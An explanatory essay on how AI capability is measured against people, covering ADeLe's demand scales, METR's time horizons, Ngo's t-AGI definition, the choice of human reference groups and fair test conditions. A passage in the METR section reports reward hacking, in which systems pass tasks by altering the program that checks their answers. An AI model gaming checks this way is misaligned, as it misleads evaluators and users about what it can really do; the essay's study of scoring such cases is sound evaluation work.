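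To measure a system's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each demand level and fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 in an S shape:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here *d* is the demand level, *k* is how steeply the curve falls, and *a* is the system's ability. When *d* equals *a*, the formula gives 1/2, so a system's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For each level, the researchers use only questions on which no other demand is higher. Otherwise a hard chemistry question that also required difficult mathematics could make a system's chemistry look worse than it is.

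Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If an examiner filled the test with extra copies of the level 5 questions, that percentage would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability score. Changing the mix of questions could therefore affect whether the model meets a capability threshold of "60% correct" but not whether it meets one of "level 4".

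The top of the scale is less reliable. Few of the questions are very hard, so the researchers add an assumed point to every curve, with zero success at level 20, and give it half the total weight in the fit. The reported abilities above 5 depend partly on that assumption.

### How well the ratings predict success

If the ratings capture what makes questions difficult for machines, they should help predict which new questions a system will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model for each of 15 AI systems. Each model estimated its system's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess.

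They scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the system got right receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same predictions directly from the text of the questions.

| What was new to the predictor | AUROC using demand ratings | AUROC using a trained language model |
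|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings had their largest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, which matter most to anyone deciding whether to use a system for something new. Even there, the predictor ranked one pair in four in the wrong order. That accuracy is good enough to help a company choose between two systems for a type of work, but a hospital could not rely on it to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

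Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a blog post about the published version, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the preprint, 0.88 and 0.87 are these two models' AUROC values on new questions from familiar tasks, so "accuracy" may refer loosely to the same figures. As an example of what a demand scale can clear up, the post describes how a single model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the tests demand different levels of it. Two people who cite those results for and against machine reasoning may both have read them correctly.

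ADeLe's first version covers only text. The strongest system in the preprint, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Newer systems would probably fail too few questions for the upper levels to be informative. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales by re-rating the hardest questions with a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+, which would leave the older scores valid.

### Adding the world's population

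Knowing that an AI system is at level 4 for critical thinking on ADeLe's scales doesn't tell us how many people could do as well. We also can't compare that level with level 4 for attention, because the two are defined by different rubrics. James Watt's horsepower gave very different machines a common unit. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to do the same for ADeLe's scales, using the share of the world's population who would succeed.

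If *p* is that share, the level of a question is:

L = −log_B(p)

Each step up the scale divides the share of people who succeed by the base, B. ADeLe's original rule of thumb used a base of 10 for every scale, so one person in ten could answer a level 1 question and one in 100 a level 2 question. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each group of scales. The table shows how much difference this makes.

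| Base | Where it comes from | Level of a question that 2% of people can answer | People who can answer a level 3 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Original assumption | 1.70 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5.1 | Estimate for knowledge | 2.40 | About 1 in 130 |
| 32 | Estimate for Volume | 1.13 | About 1 in 33,000 |

To find the base for a given demand, the researchers take the questions on which that demand is highest, average −log₁₀(p) at each rubric level, and fit a straight line. For knowledge, the line rises by 0.71 per level, so the base is 10^0.71, or about 5.1. For comprehension, the base is only 1.6, so the rubric's upper levels are much easier for people than the original rule assumed. For understanding other minds, the line slopes downward, meaning that questions with higher ratings came out as easier. The researchers attribute this to having too few questions at the upper levels.

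The paper also prints an older formula, L = log_B(√B/p), and uses a version of it in the calibration. This formula equals ½ − log_B(p), so it puts every question half a level higher. The shift does not affect the estimated bases, which depend only on the slope of the line. But at base 10, a question that 2% of people can answer is at level 1.70 under one formula and 2.20 under the other. A contract with a threshold of "level 2" would have to specify which formula applies.

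Ordinary ability covers only a small part of this scale. At base 10, a question that half of humanity can answer is at level 0.30, and the range from there to level 5 represents increasingly rare performance. Defining "as good as a typical person" would therefore require fractional levels, but the rubrics only provide whole levels.

### Estimates in place of measurements

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate what share of all people alive would answer each one correctly. The estimates start from published results, including international school tests. One question gives the length of a man's steps and a formula, and asks for his walking speed. Of the 15-year-olds who took it, 19% got it right. The model receives the question, that percentage and a description of the students, and makes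 its estimate allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness. The researchers used five models and 27 versions of each prompt.

The researchers could not check the estimates for the whole world because no true figures exist to compare them with. Instead, they tested whether the models could use one subgroup's results, such as those of women or of one country, to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. One set of questions came from ICAR, a free collection of reasoning puzzles, and another from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science.

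The useful comparison is with doing nothing, which means taking the subgroup's success rate as the estimate for everyone.

| Test | Method | Mean error | Correlation with the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | Language models | 0.03–0.04 | 0.92–0.98 |
| ICAR | Unadjusted subgroup rates | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | Language models | 0.12–0.16 | 0.53–0.71 |
| TIMSS | Unadjusted subgroup rates | 0.13 | 0.83 |

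An error of 0.03 is three percentage points. The language models roughly halved the error on ICAR, but on TIMSS they left it about the same or made it worse, and their ranking of the questions by difficulty was less accurate than the ranking from the raw figures.

Romero and colleagues found two groups of countries in the TIMSS results. The models' estimates correlated with the truth at about 0.59 in the first group, which included the United States, England and Australia, but at about 0.02 in the second, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They argue that the method therefore fails predictably. Knowing where it fails is useful, but most people live outside the English-speaking countries where it works best, so it is least reliable for much of the population it is supposed to represent.

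The ICAR result is also an easier case than it looks. Most people in its original sample were students, about three quarters of them in the United States, and every subgroup formed part of the total that the models had to estimate. Going from there to adults who never attended school is a much longer step. Until somebody tests such people, the world-population levels are language models' estimates and not measurements. (Samples of people in AI research are often unrepresentative in similar ways.)

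### Whether the scale is circular

Researchers base the scale on people's results, then use it to judge whether machines match people. Romero and colleagues deny that this is circular. They argue that someone could take the average foot size of the world's population as a unit of length, then use it to measure particular people's feet and other objects.

This is a good answer as far as units go. Learning that a man's foot is 1.1 units long is informative even though feet defined the unit. Researchers could likewise place groups of people on the finished scale. Romero and colleagues suggest that well-educated students might score above the world average for metacognition and below it for everyday knowledge.

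A table is longer than a chair whoever's feet set the unit of length, but one question may be harder than another for people and easier for machines. GPT-4, for example, did well at writing but failed at counting letters. If the order of difficulty for machines were completely different from the order for people, a machine could not have a level on the human scale. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same questions, if researchers have a good measure of difficulty. ADeLe's results support this, since the models generally did worse as the demand ratings rose. But this finding covers only certain scales and models, and researchers would have to check it again for new ones.

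The comparison with feet also doesn't address a second problem, which is that language models may share the same errors. One language model rates the questions, others estimate how many people could answer them, and the resulting scale is used to measure language models. If these models share a false belief about what people find hard, that belief becomes part of the scale. Testing a few hundred people in countries where the estimates failed would guard against this better than adding a sixth model.

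### Human working time as a scale

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, measures difficulty much more simply, by how long a task takes a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

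METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated with new results, explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do the tasks as quickly as possible. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). One very slow person affects this less than they would affect an ordinary average. The AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve like ADeLe's, but with the logarithm of human time in place of the demand level, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes.

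The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A system with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who gave it the same two-hour job every day might therefore find that it succeeded every time or failed every time.

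The ADeLe Team point out that the time horizon resembles their Volume scale, which also uses the logarithm of human time. The two measures treat repetitive work differently. Ten simple additions in one question have a higher Volume than a single addition, and they are harder to get entirely right. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. METR excludes such collections, and would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks must consist of connected steps, as in debugging a complex program, where each repair reveals the next problem.

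The team also object that one dimension cannot explain or predict as much as 18. A horizon alone does not show whether a system fails long tasks because it lacks knowledge, loses track of its plan or misjudges what it knows. But a single number is easier to write into a forecast or a rule, and anyone who has had a job can understand the unit.

### What the required success rate does to the horizon

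On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures determine the whole logistic curve, so one can calculate the horizons it implies for stricter cut-offs.

If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*k*. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (289/27)^*k* and *k* is about 0.585. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so 99 = (289/*t*)^0.585 and *t* is about 0.11 minutes.

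| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Arithmetic |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Arithmetic |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Arithmetic |

The last three rows show how the cut-off would matter if the curve held that far, and are not findings about the model. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If design mistakes made two tasks in 100 impossible, no system could reach 99% on the set.

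The cut-off also changes forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. The gap between a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes is about 3.4 doublings. At the four-month rate, AI would therefore reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 14 months after it reached 50%. This assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, which METR's results so far roughly support.

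### Where the measurement runs out

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR can therefore test a threshold of one working day, but one working month is far outside its range.

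As of its latest update, METR had no time horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It advises readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable systems, because it has limited capacity and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. A missing figure is therefore not evidence that a model is less capable.

Human reference times are least reliable for the longest tasks. Few of these tasks have measured times, because paying several experts to spend days on each is expensive. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. Leaving out people who failed a task makes it look shorter than if they had kept working until they finished. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, because its contractors start with as little background as a new employee.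 An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new freelancer could do in eight hours than to what an established employee could do in that time.

Changing the tasks also changes the result. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the older set and 214 minutes on the larger set that METR adopted in January 2026. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and recent models' values fell by up to 20%. Even a 20% reduction would leave GPT-5 at 171 minutes on the larger set. If a contract had set a threshold of two and a half hours, GPT-5 would have met it on the larger set but not on the older one.

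Examiners also have to decide how to score cheating. A system may pass without doing the work, for example by altering the program that checks its answer. AI researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it automatically and by hand, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

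Suppose a system passes 60 of 100 attempts but cheated in ten of those passes. Its success rate is 60% if those ten count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and about 56% (50 of 90) if the examiner discards them. Counting them as successes is wrong for a test of ability, since the system did not do the work. Counting them as failures may underestimate what the system could have done without cheating, though someone who wants to use it has little reason to assume it would have passed.

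All these figures concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other activities, including driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects a single system's horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so it might manage hours of one kind of work and seconds of another.

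### Comparing machines with people on a deadline

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, but no point on the scale marks human level. Given enough time, a competent professional can finish jobs of almost any length in her field, so a horizon of two hours or two weeks is not by itself above or below her level. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) had proposed a definition that allows this comparison by limiting the experts' time. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task.

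| Time the experts have | Examples of tasks a t-AGI would have to win at |
|---|---|
| One second | Recognising objects, answering trivia questions |
| One minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| One hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, writing short articles |
| One day | Negotiating business deals, reviewing scientific papers |
| One month | Founding a startup, making new scientific discoveries |
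| One year | Basically everything |

The time limit applies only to the people, though Ngo expects that a machine that can do a task at all will nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. He compares machines with experts because most people have barely tried most tasks, which makes "better than most humans at chess" vague and uninteresting. He extends the definition to groups with the (t, n)-AGI, which beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. By "superintelligence" he typically means a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.

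A 16-hour time horizon does not make a system a 16-hour AGI, because the horizon requires success half the time on software-related tasks, while Ngo's definition requires beating most experts across most cognitive work. Ngo does not specify what share "most" means in either case, so his cut-off is as vague as the one in Levels of AGI. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs, but he offered this as his impression and did not base it on a test.

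In the discussion below Ngo's post, one commenter argued that a time limit leaves out the years an expert has spent preparing. The commenter's example was the physicist Ed Witten, who could answer questions about string theory in one second that no AI of the time could answer at all, because he had spent decades building up his intuitions. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to choose questions to suit one expert's past work, and that an AI could equally choose questions that no person could answer in a second. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the test conditions have to specify what the experts know at the start.

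The same commenter objected that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, and he expected AI to manage it soon. He thought a month spent inventing a new kind of laser sensor would stay beyond language models unless researchers found new methods. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. He could still be right if horizons are very uneven, as METR expects. If one kind of work has a horizon 100 times longer than another, the gap is fewer than seven doublings, and at one doubling every four months the shorter horizon would reach the longer one's current level in a little over two years.

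## Choosing the people and the test conditions

A "human" threshold always refers to particular people working under particular conditions. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for visual games and puzzles, compares machines with human results from four benchmarks, each of which tested different people. The ARC-AGI-3 results come from members of the public. GameWorld tested two graduate students in computer science, and *VISTA* uses only the novice player's results. AI GameStore recruited 106 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, while Baby Vision tested 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

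### One score, two percentiles

Suppose a program scores 70 out of 100 on a test about tax. An examiner gives the same test to a random sample of adults and to a sample of accountants. The figures are invented, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. The program's percentile in a group is:

percentile = 100 × Φ((x − m)/s)

Here x is the program's score, m is the group's mean, s is the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

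| Reference group | Mean | Standard deviation | (x − m)/s | Program's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | 50 | 15 | 1.33 | 91st |
| Accountants | 80 | 8 | −1.25 | 11th |

The program passes a threshold set at the 50th percentile of adults and fails one set at the 50th percentile of accountants. Recruitment also affects whether it passes. The program is at the 91st percentile among non-accountants and the 11th among accountants. If the examiner advertises for volunteers and a fifth of them are accountants, the program's percentile among the volunteers is (0.8 × 91) + (0.2 × 11), or about 75. It would then fail a threshold set at the 90th percentile, which it passed when the examiner sampled adults at random.

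### What each group is good for

The median adult is a sensible comparison for abilities that nearly everyone uses, such as following a conversation, but a poor one for specialised skills. A program needs to know very little tax law to beat someone who has never studied any. Restricting the group to educated adults, as DeepMind's protocol does, raises the standard for school subjects but hardly changes it for tax law. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, are quick and cheap to recruit, but they are self-selected, and those paid a fixed amount per task earn more by hurrying.

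A company deciding whether to give a specialist's work to a program should compare the program with specialists whose expertise matches the tasks. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments. The researchers recruited experts for the human baseline, 74% of them with doctorates, and matched each one to questions in their own subfield. Without this matching, a biologist's guesses about physics would have counted as expert performance. The published percentages are all consistent with a group of 39 people, only seven of whom would be physicists.

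*TasteVal* (2026) sets a higher standard. It measures how good AI systems are at deciding which experiments to run, and compares them with 24 researchers who had worked on closely related problems. The organisers paid each researcher to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best human attempt is the baseline.

A baseline set by the best human depends on how many people attempt the task. If *n* experts come from the same population, the best of them is on average at the *n*/(*n* + 1) point of that population, which is the 67th percentile for two experts and the 91st for ten. Increasing the number of experts from two to ten would therefore make "the best human" considerably harder to beat, even if no expert improved. A contract that uses the best human as its reference should state how many people must attempt each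 task.

Teams raise the standard further if their members have different skills. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data science competition in which GPT-4o, working alone, would have placed 14th out of 29 teams. A newer system, Claude Code, did better but was still well below the best teams in every subject area. GPT-4o was an old model by then, so its rank is weak evidence of what current systems can do. The report also treats the best teams as examples of people and AI working together, so the "human" side of the comparison had help from AI.

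Even with the right group, a percentile can hide an unusual pattern of results. *ALE-Bench* (2025) used past programming contests to rate AI systems on the same scale as human contestants. The model o4-mini-high had a rating in the top 11.8% of contestants, but it reached a performance of at least 1,600 on only 32.5% of problems, while people with similar ratings did so on 56.2%. A few very strong results had made up for many weak ones. An employer who relied on the rating would overestimate how consistently the model performs.

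### Small samples and particular societies

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build and improve other AI agents, had two people attempt each task. According to the paper, tests of AI agents rarely include people at all, so two is an improvement. But small samples can easily give the wrong answer. Suppose another program scores 76 on the invented tax test, four points below the average accountant. The average score of two randomly chosen accountants has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (8/√2) and falls below 76 about 24% of the time. The program would therefore outscore the accountants in nearly one in four studies of this size, even though it is worse than the average accountant. With 30 accountants, this would happen in about one study in 300.

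A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who make up most of the participants in their experiments. AI researchers often test similar people. ARC Prize tested all its players for ARC-AGI-3 at one centre in San Francisco. The experts in *SciPredict* came from more varied places, including Argentina, Mexico and Colombia, but 92% had a postgraduate degree.

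How much this matters depends on how far schooling and culture produce the skill being tested. As Burnell and colleagues note, people have no separate sense for text and take it in through sight or touch. They also have to learn to read, so any written test partly measures schooling. Tests of abilities that look more basic can also partly measure schooling. Some critics of neural networks point out that people can learn to recognise and draw a new handwritten character from a single example ("one-shot learning"), while a network may need many. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, replies that adults can do this only because they have already had extensive practice with other handwritten figures outside the laboratory, partly from learning to write.

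Testing people with less schooling would lower the human baseline for reading and arithmetic, so a machine could reach human level just because the examiner recruited in more countries. For a contract about office work, trained office workers are still the right comparison. But a claim about people in general needs a much broader sample than an examiner could recruit in San Francisco, and language models' estimates of how the world's population would perform are not yet good enough to replace that sample.

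### When somebody tests the experts

People often assume that experts are good at a task without measuring them. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), measuring them changed how good a machine's result looked. The task was to predict which of two designs had won an A/B test, an experiment in which a company shows different designs to different users. The researchers scored predictions with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their AI judge scored 0.31 on the half of the cases it chose to answer, which sounds poor for a tool people might use to make decisions.

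The researchers then gave the task to human experts, who were right 48.5% of the time and had a kappa of −0.03. They did no better when they were confident (49.3% correct). The AI judge's score was at least as good as theirs, though it had looked weak compared with an imagined expert's. The evidence that the AI judge is better is not strong, because its range of uncertainty (0.025 to 0.555) overlaps with the experts' (−0.24 to 0.17).

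A majority vote of 15 experts got 24 of 50 cases right. The researchers attribute this to the experts sharing the same errors. That may be true, but the vote alone does not establish it, because pooling people who are individually at chance would not help even if their errors were independent. If each expert had been right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 15 would have been right about 79% of the time.

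Readers can only check a human baseline if the report describes it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had and how they recruited them. They should also describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the AI test. A developer who compares, for example, the average of a model's runs with the single best person has to justify that choice. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and give another point of reference.

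*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard, which covers much more than human baselines. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

### What a failed test shows

Even well-chosen people and machines can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, addresses this with a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface. They may understand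 falling and simply have poor control of their hands.

Allowing for such limits can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that he also lacked the competence to learn it.

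Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it accounts for each side's constraints. He identifies three ways to do this, each based on an experiment with programs that classify images.

One way to make a comparison between humans and machines fairer is to give the machines human limits. A change to a photograph that is too small for people to see can make a program call a cat a dog. People might resist the change only because of the limits of the human eye, and not because they process images in a deeply different way. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several programs and searched for changes that still fooled them. These changes gave the cat doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

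Researchers can also match the test conditions by giving people the same limits as the machine. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls a "crossword puzzle". A person would never volunteer that answer, but these programs must choose from a fixed list with no "none of these" option. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice, with labels such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

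Firestone's remaining factor is task alignment, which can mean giving people and programs different material. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the piece is below a certain size. Programs shown the same pieces got worse gradually, which suggested that they recognised things in a fundamentally different way from people. But the researchers had chosen those pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces that suited the program instead, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

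One gap between networks and people remained after these allowances. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. The networks easily learned other relations, such as whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance on sameness. Poor visual resolution could not explain the failure, and neither could the answer format, since people chose between the same two answers. The result concerns the networks of that period, but it is a good example of a failure that counts as evidence of a missing ability.

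A capability threshold often concerns something narrower than Firestone's question of whether machines process information as people do. If a small sticker makes a driverless car misread a stop sign, the car fails a safety threshold even if a person with a camera for an eye would make the same mistake. Allowing for a system's constraints matters more when somebody concludes that the system *cannot* do something, because a developer may soon be able to remove the constraint.

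### Judging machines too harshly

Buckner argues that critics often compare machines with an exaggerated idea of people. He calls this "anthropofabulation", which combines the assumption that intelligence must look human with an inflated view of how well humans think. This bias has also distorted research on animals. In some studies, children took the test on a familiar carer's lap, while chimpanzees sat behind Plexiglas with a stranger. Researchers could overlook the difference because they assumed human reasoning did not depend on such help.

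Buckner applies the idea to the complaint that neural networks need far too much training data. He concludes that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes might get tens of thousands of examples of it, although the session seems like only one. People see roughly ten to twelve distinct images a second, which gives 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes, and the brain replays experiences during sleep.

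This only partly answers the complaint. Buckner also reports that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Each of Lee's games would have to count as 2,000 to match that. Mental replay might add a great deal, but nobody has shown that it adds that much.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) describe two ways of underrating language models. One is "auxiliary oversight", which means blaming a failure on missing ability when something else caused it. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, and the models had no preparation. When Lampinen put a few worked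 examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Here a fairer comparison reversed a published finding, even though the human results stayed the same. Lampinen could also have tested people without training, but that would have answered the different question of how well each side does with no preparation.

A model can also fail because it does too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf ran a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Interference inside the model can also cause errors. In one experiment, a network had learned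 a general method for a type of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier still caused mistakes on new problems until further training removed those memorised answers.

Their other bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a successful method as not genuine because people use a different one. Suppose a model adds correctly with a general procedure unlike the one children learn at school. Concluding from that difference alone that the model cannot really add would show this bias. The same conclusion would be justified for a model that had only memorised a large set of sums, because it would fail on new ones.

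### Judging machines too generously

People also make the opposite error and credit machines with abilities because their output looks human. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, illustrates this with photographs of a smiling baby, monkey and robot. The baby is probably happy, but a monkey's smile signals terror, and the robot is running a program that moves its face. A chatbot's fluent answer similarly encourages people to assume that the chatbot has the understanding a person would need to write it.

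Mitchell, an AI researcher, recommends testing AI with the methods psychologists use to study infants and animals, who cannot explain their own thinking either. The most important method is to look for other explanations for a result and design an experiment that could rule them out. Clever Hans, a German horse, became famous in 1904 for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. An official investigation found no trick. By 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

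Research on infants shows how long this process can take. A 2007 study found that babies preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill, rather than one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both the helping and the pushing scenes, the preference disappeared. The original study's first author challenged that result in 2015, and in 2024 an experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell considers such persistent checking rare in AI.

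Her own group examined the rules that AI models and people gave for their answers on ConceptARC, a set of simple coloured-grid puzzles. When the models produced the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. OpenAI's o3 got at least one right answer from a rule that did not fit the examples. Counting only correct grids would overstate how well such a model would do on puzzles where that kind of shortcut fails. When given the puzzles as images, models also sometimes stated the intended rule but misjudged the size of the grid, so their scores understated their reasoning.

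Mitchell also advises changing questions in ways that should not matter. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that GPT-3 roughly matched or surpassed people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis rearranged the alphabet and gave the new order with each question. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did substantially worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf treat this counting as a possible obstacle separate from reasoning by analogy.

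Examiners can test that reply by giving the models a code tool and seeing whether the gap closes. Whether the original failure counts depends on the threshold. The score without a tool matters little if the system will have one in use, but a buyer has no reason to excuse the failure if it won't.

### Setting tools, time, attempts, pay and cost

Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the AI system, because tools change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet for historical dates, the test no longer measures its memory, just as a test taken with a calculator no longer measures mental arithmetic. An examiner testing memory should allow neither the people nor the system to search, but should allow both to search when testing whether they can write an accurate history essay.

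Examiners also have to record how they set up the machine, and many researchers don't. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the tests took place. Of those on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether the reasoning feature was on or off. They estimate that about half of all abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general. An incomplete description can hide a very large effect. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games. A paper reporting that doctors outperform AI may have compared good doctors with an old model on its weakest setting.

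Equal time limits can favour either side. In *ALE-Bench*, AI systems typically did better in short contests than in long ones, because they could generate and test many ideas while a person tried only a few. People made better use of the extra time in longer contests to develop sophisticated solutions. One remedy is to report results at several time limits. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, also lists repeated attempts as a condition that affects results.

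The number of attempts and their cost are best considered together. Suppose a person charges $200 for a job and always succeeds, while an AI system costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time. For $200, the system gets 20 attempts. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That figure is useful only if somebody can cheaply recognise the successful attempt. An automatic check may make this possible for a program, but for a legal opinion another lawyer would have to read 20 drafts. Attempts are also often not independent, since a system may fail the same task every time.

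Pay affects how hard people try. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a few players misread the purpose of the $5 bonus for each finished game and rushed through, abandoning hard games to look for easy ones. The organisers excluded those sessions. Even so, unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop. Many people apparently gave up early, so the failure rate partly measures patience. Examiners should decide before the test what counts as too little effort, because excluding people afterwards makes it easy to raise the human baseline until the machine falls below it.

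Changing several conditions at once makes later comparisons difficult. When ARC Prize changed its human baseline in April 2026, it also raised the maximum score per level and published new versions of 15 games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) calculates that the human action counts for those games rose by an average of 15.8%. If a system took twice as many actions as the old baseline on a level, an increase of that size would raise its score from 25% to about 34% without any change in its play. A rise in the score between March and May could therefore come from a better system, easier scoring or different games.

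Equal conditions and realistic conditions conflict most clearly in medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) compared how well physicians and AI systems diagnosed published cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The researchers barred the physicians from search engines, language models and other online sources because they could have found the answers there. They acknowledge that the ban may not reflect how doctors really work. The ban also did not make conditions completely equal, because a model may have read the cases during training.

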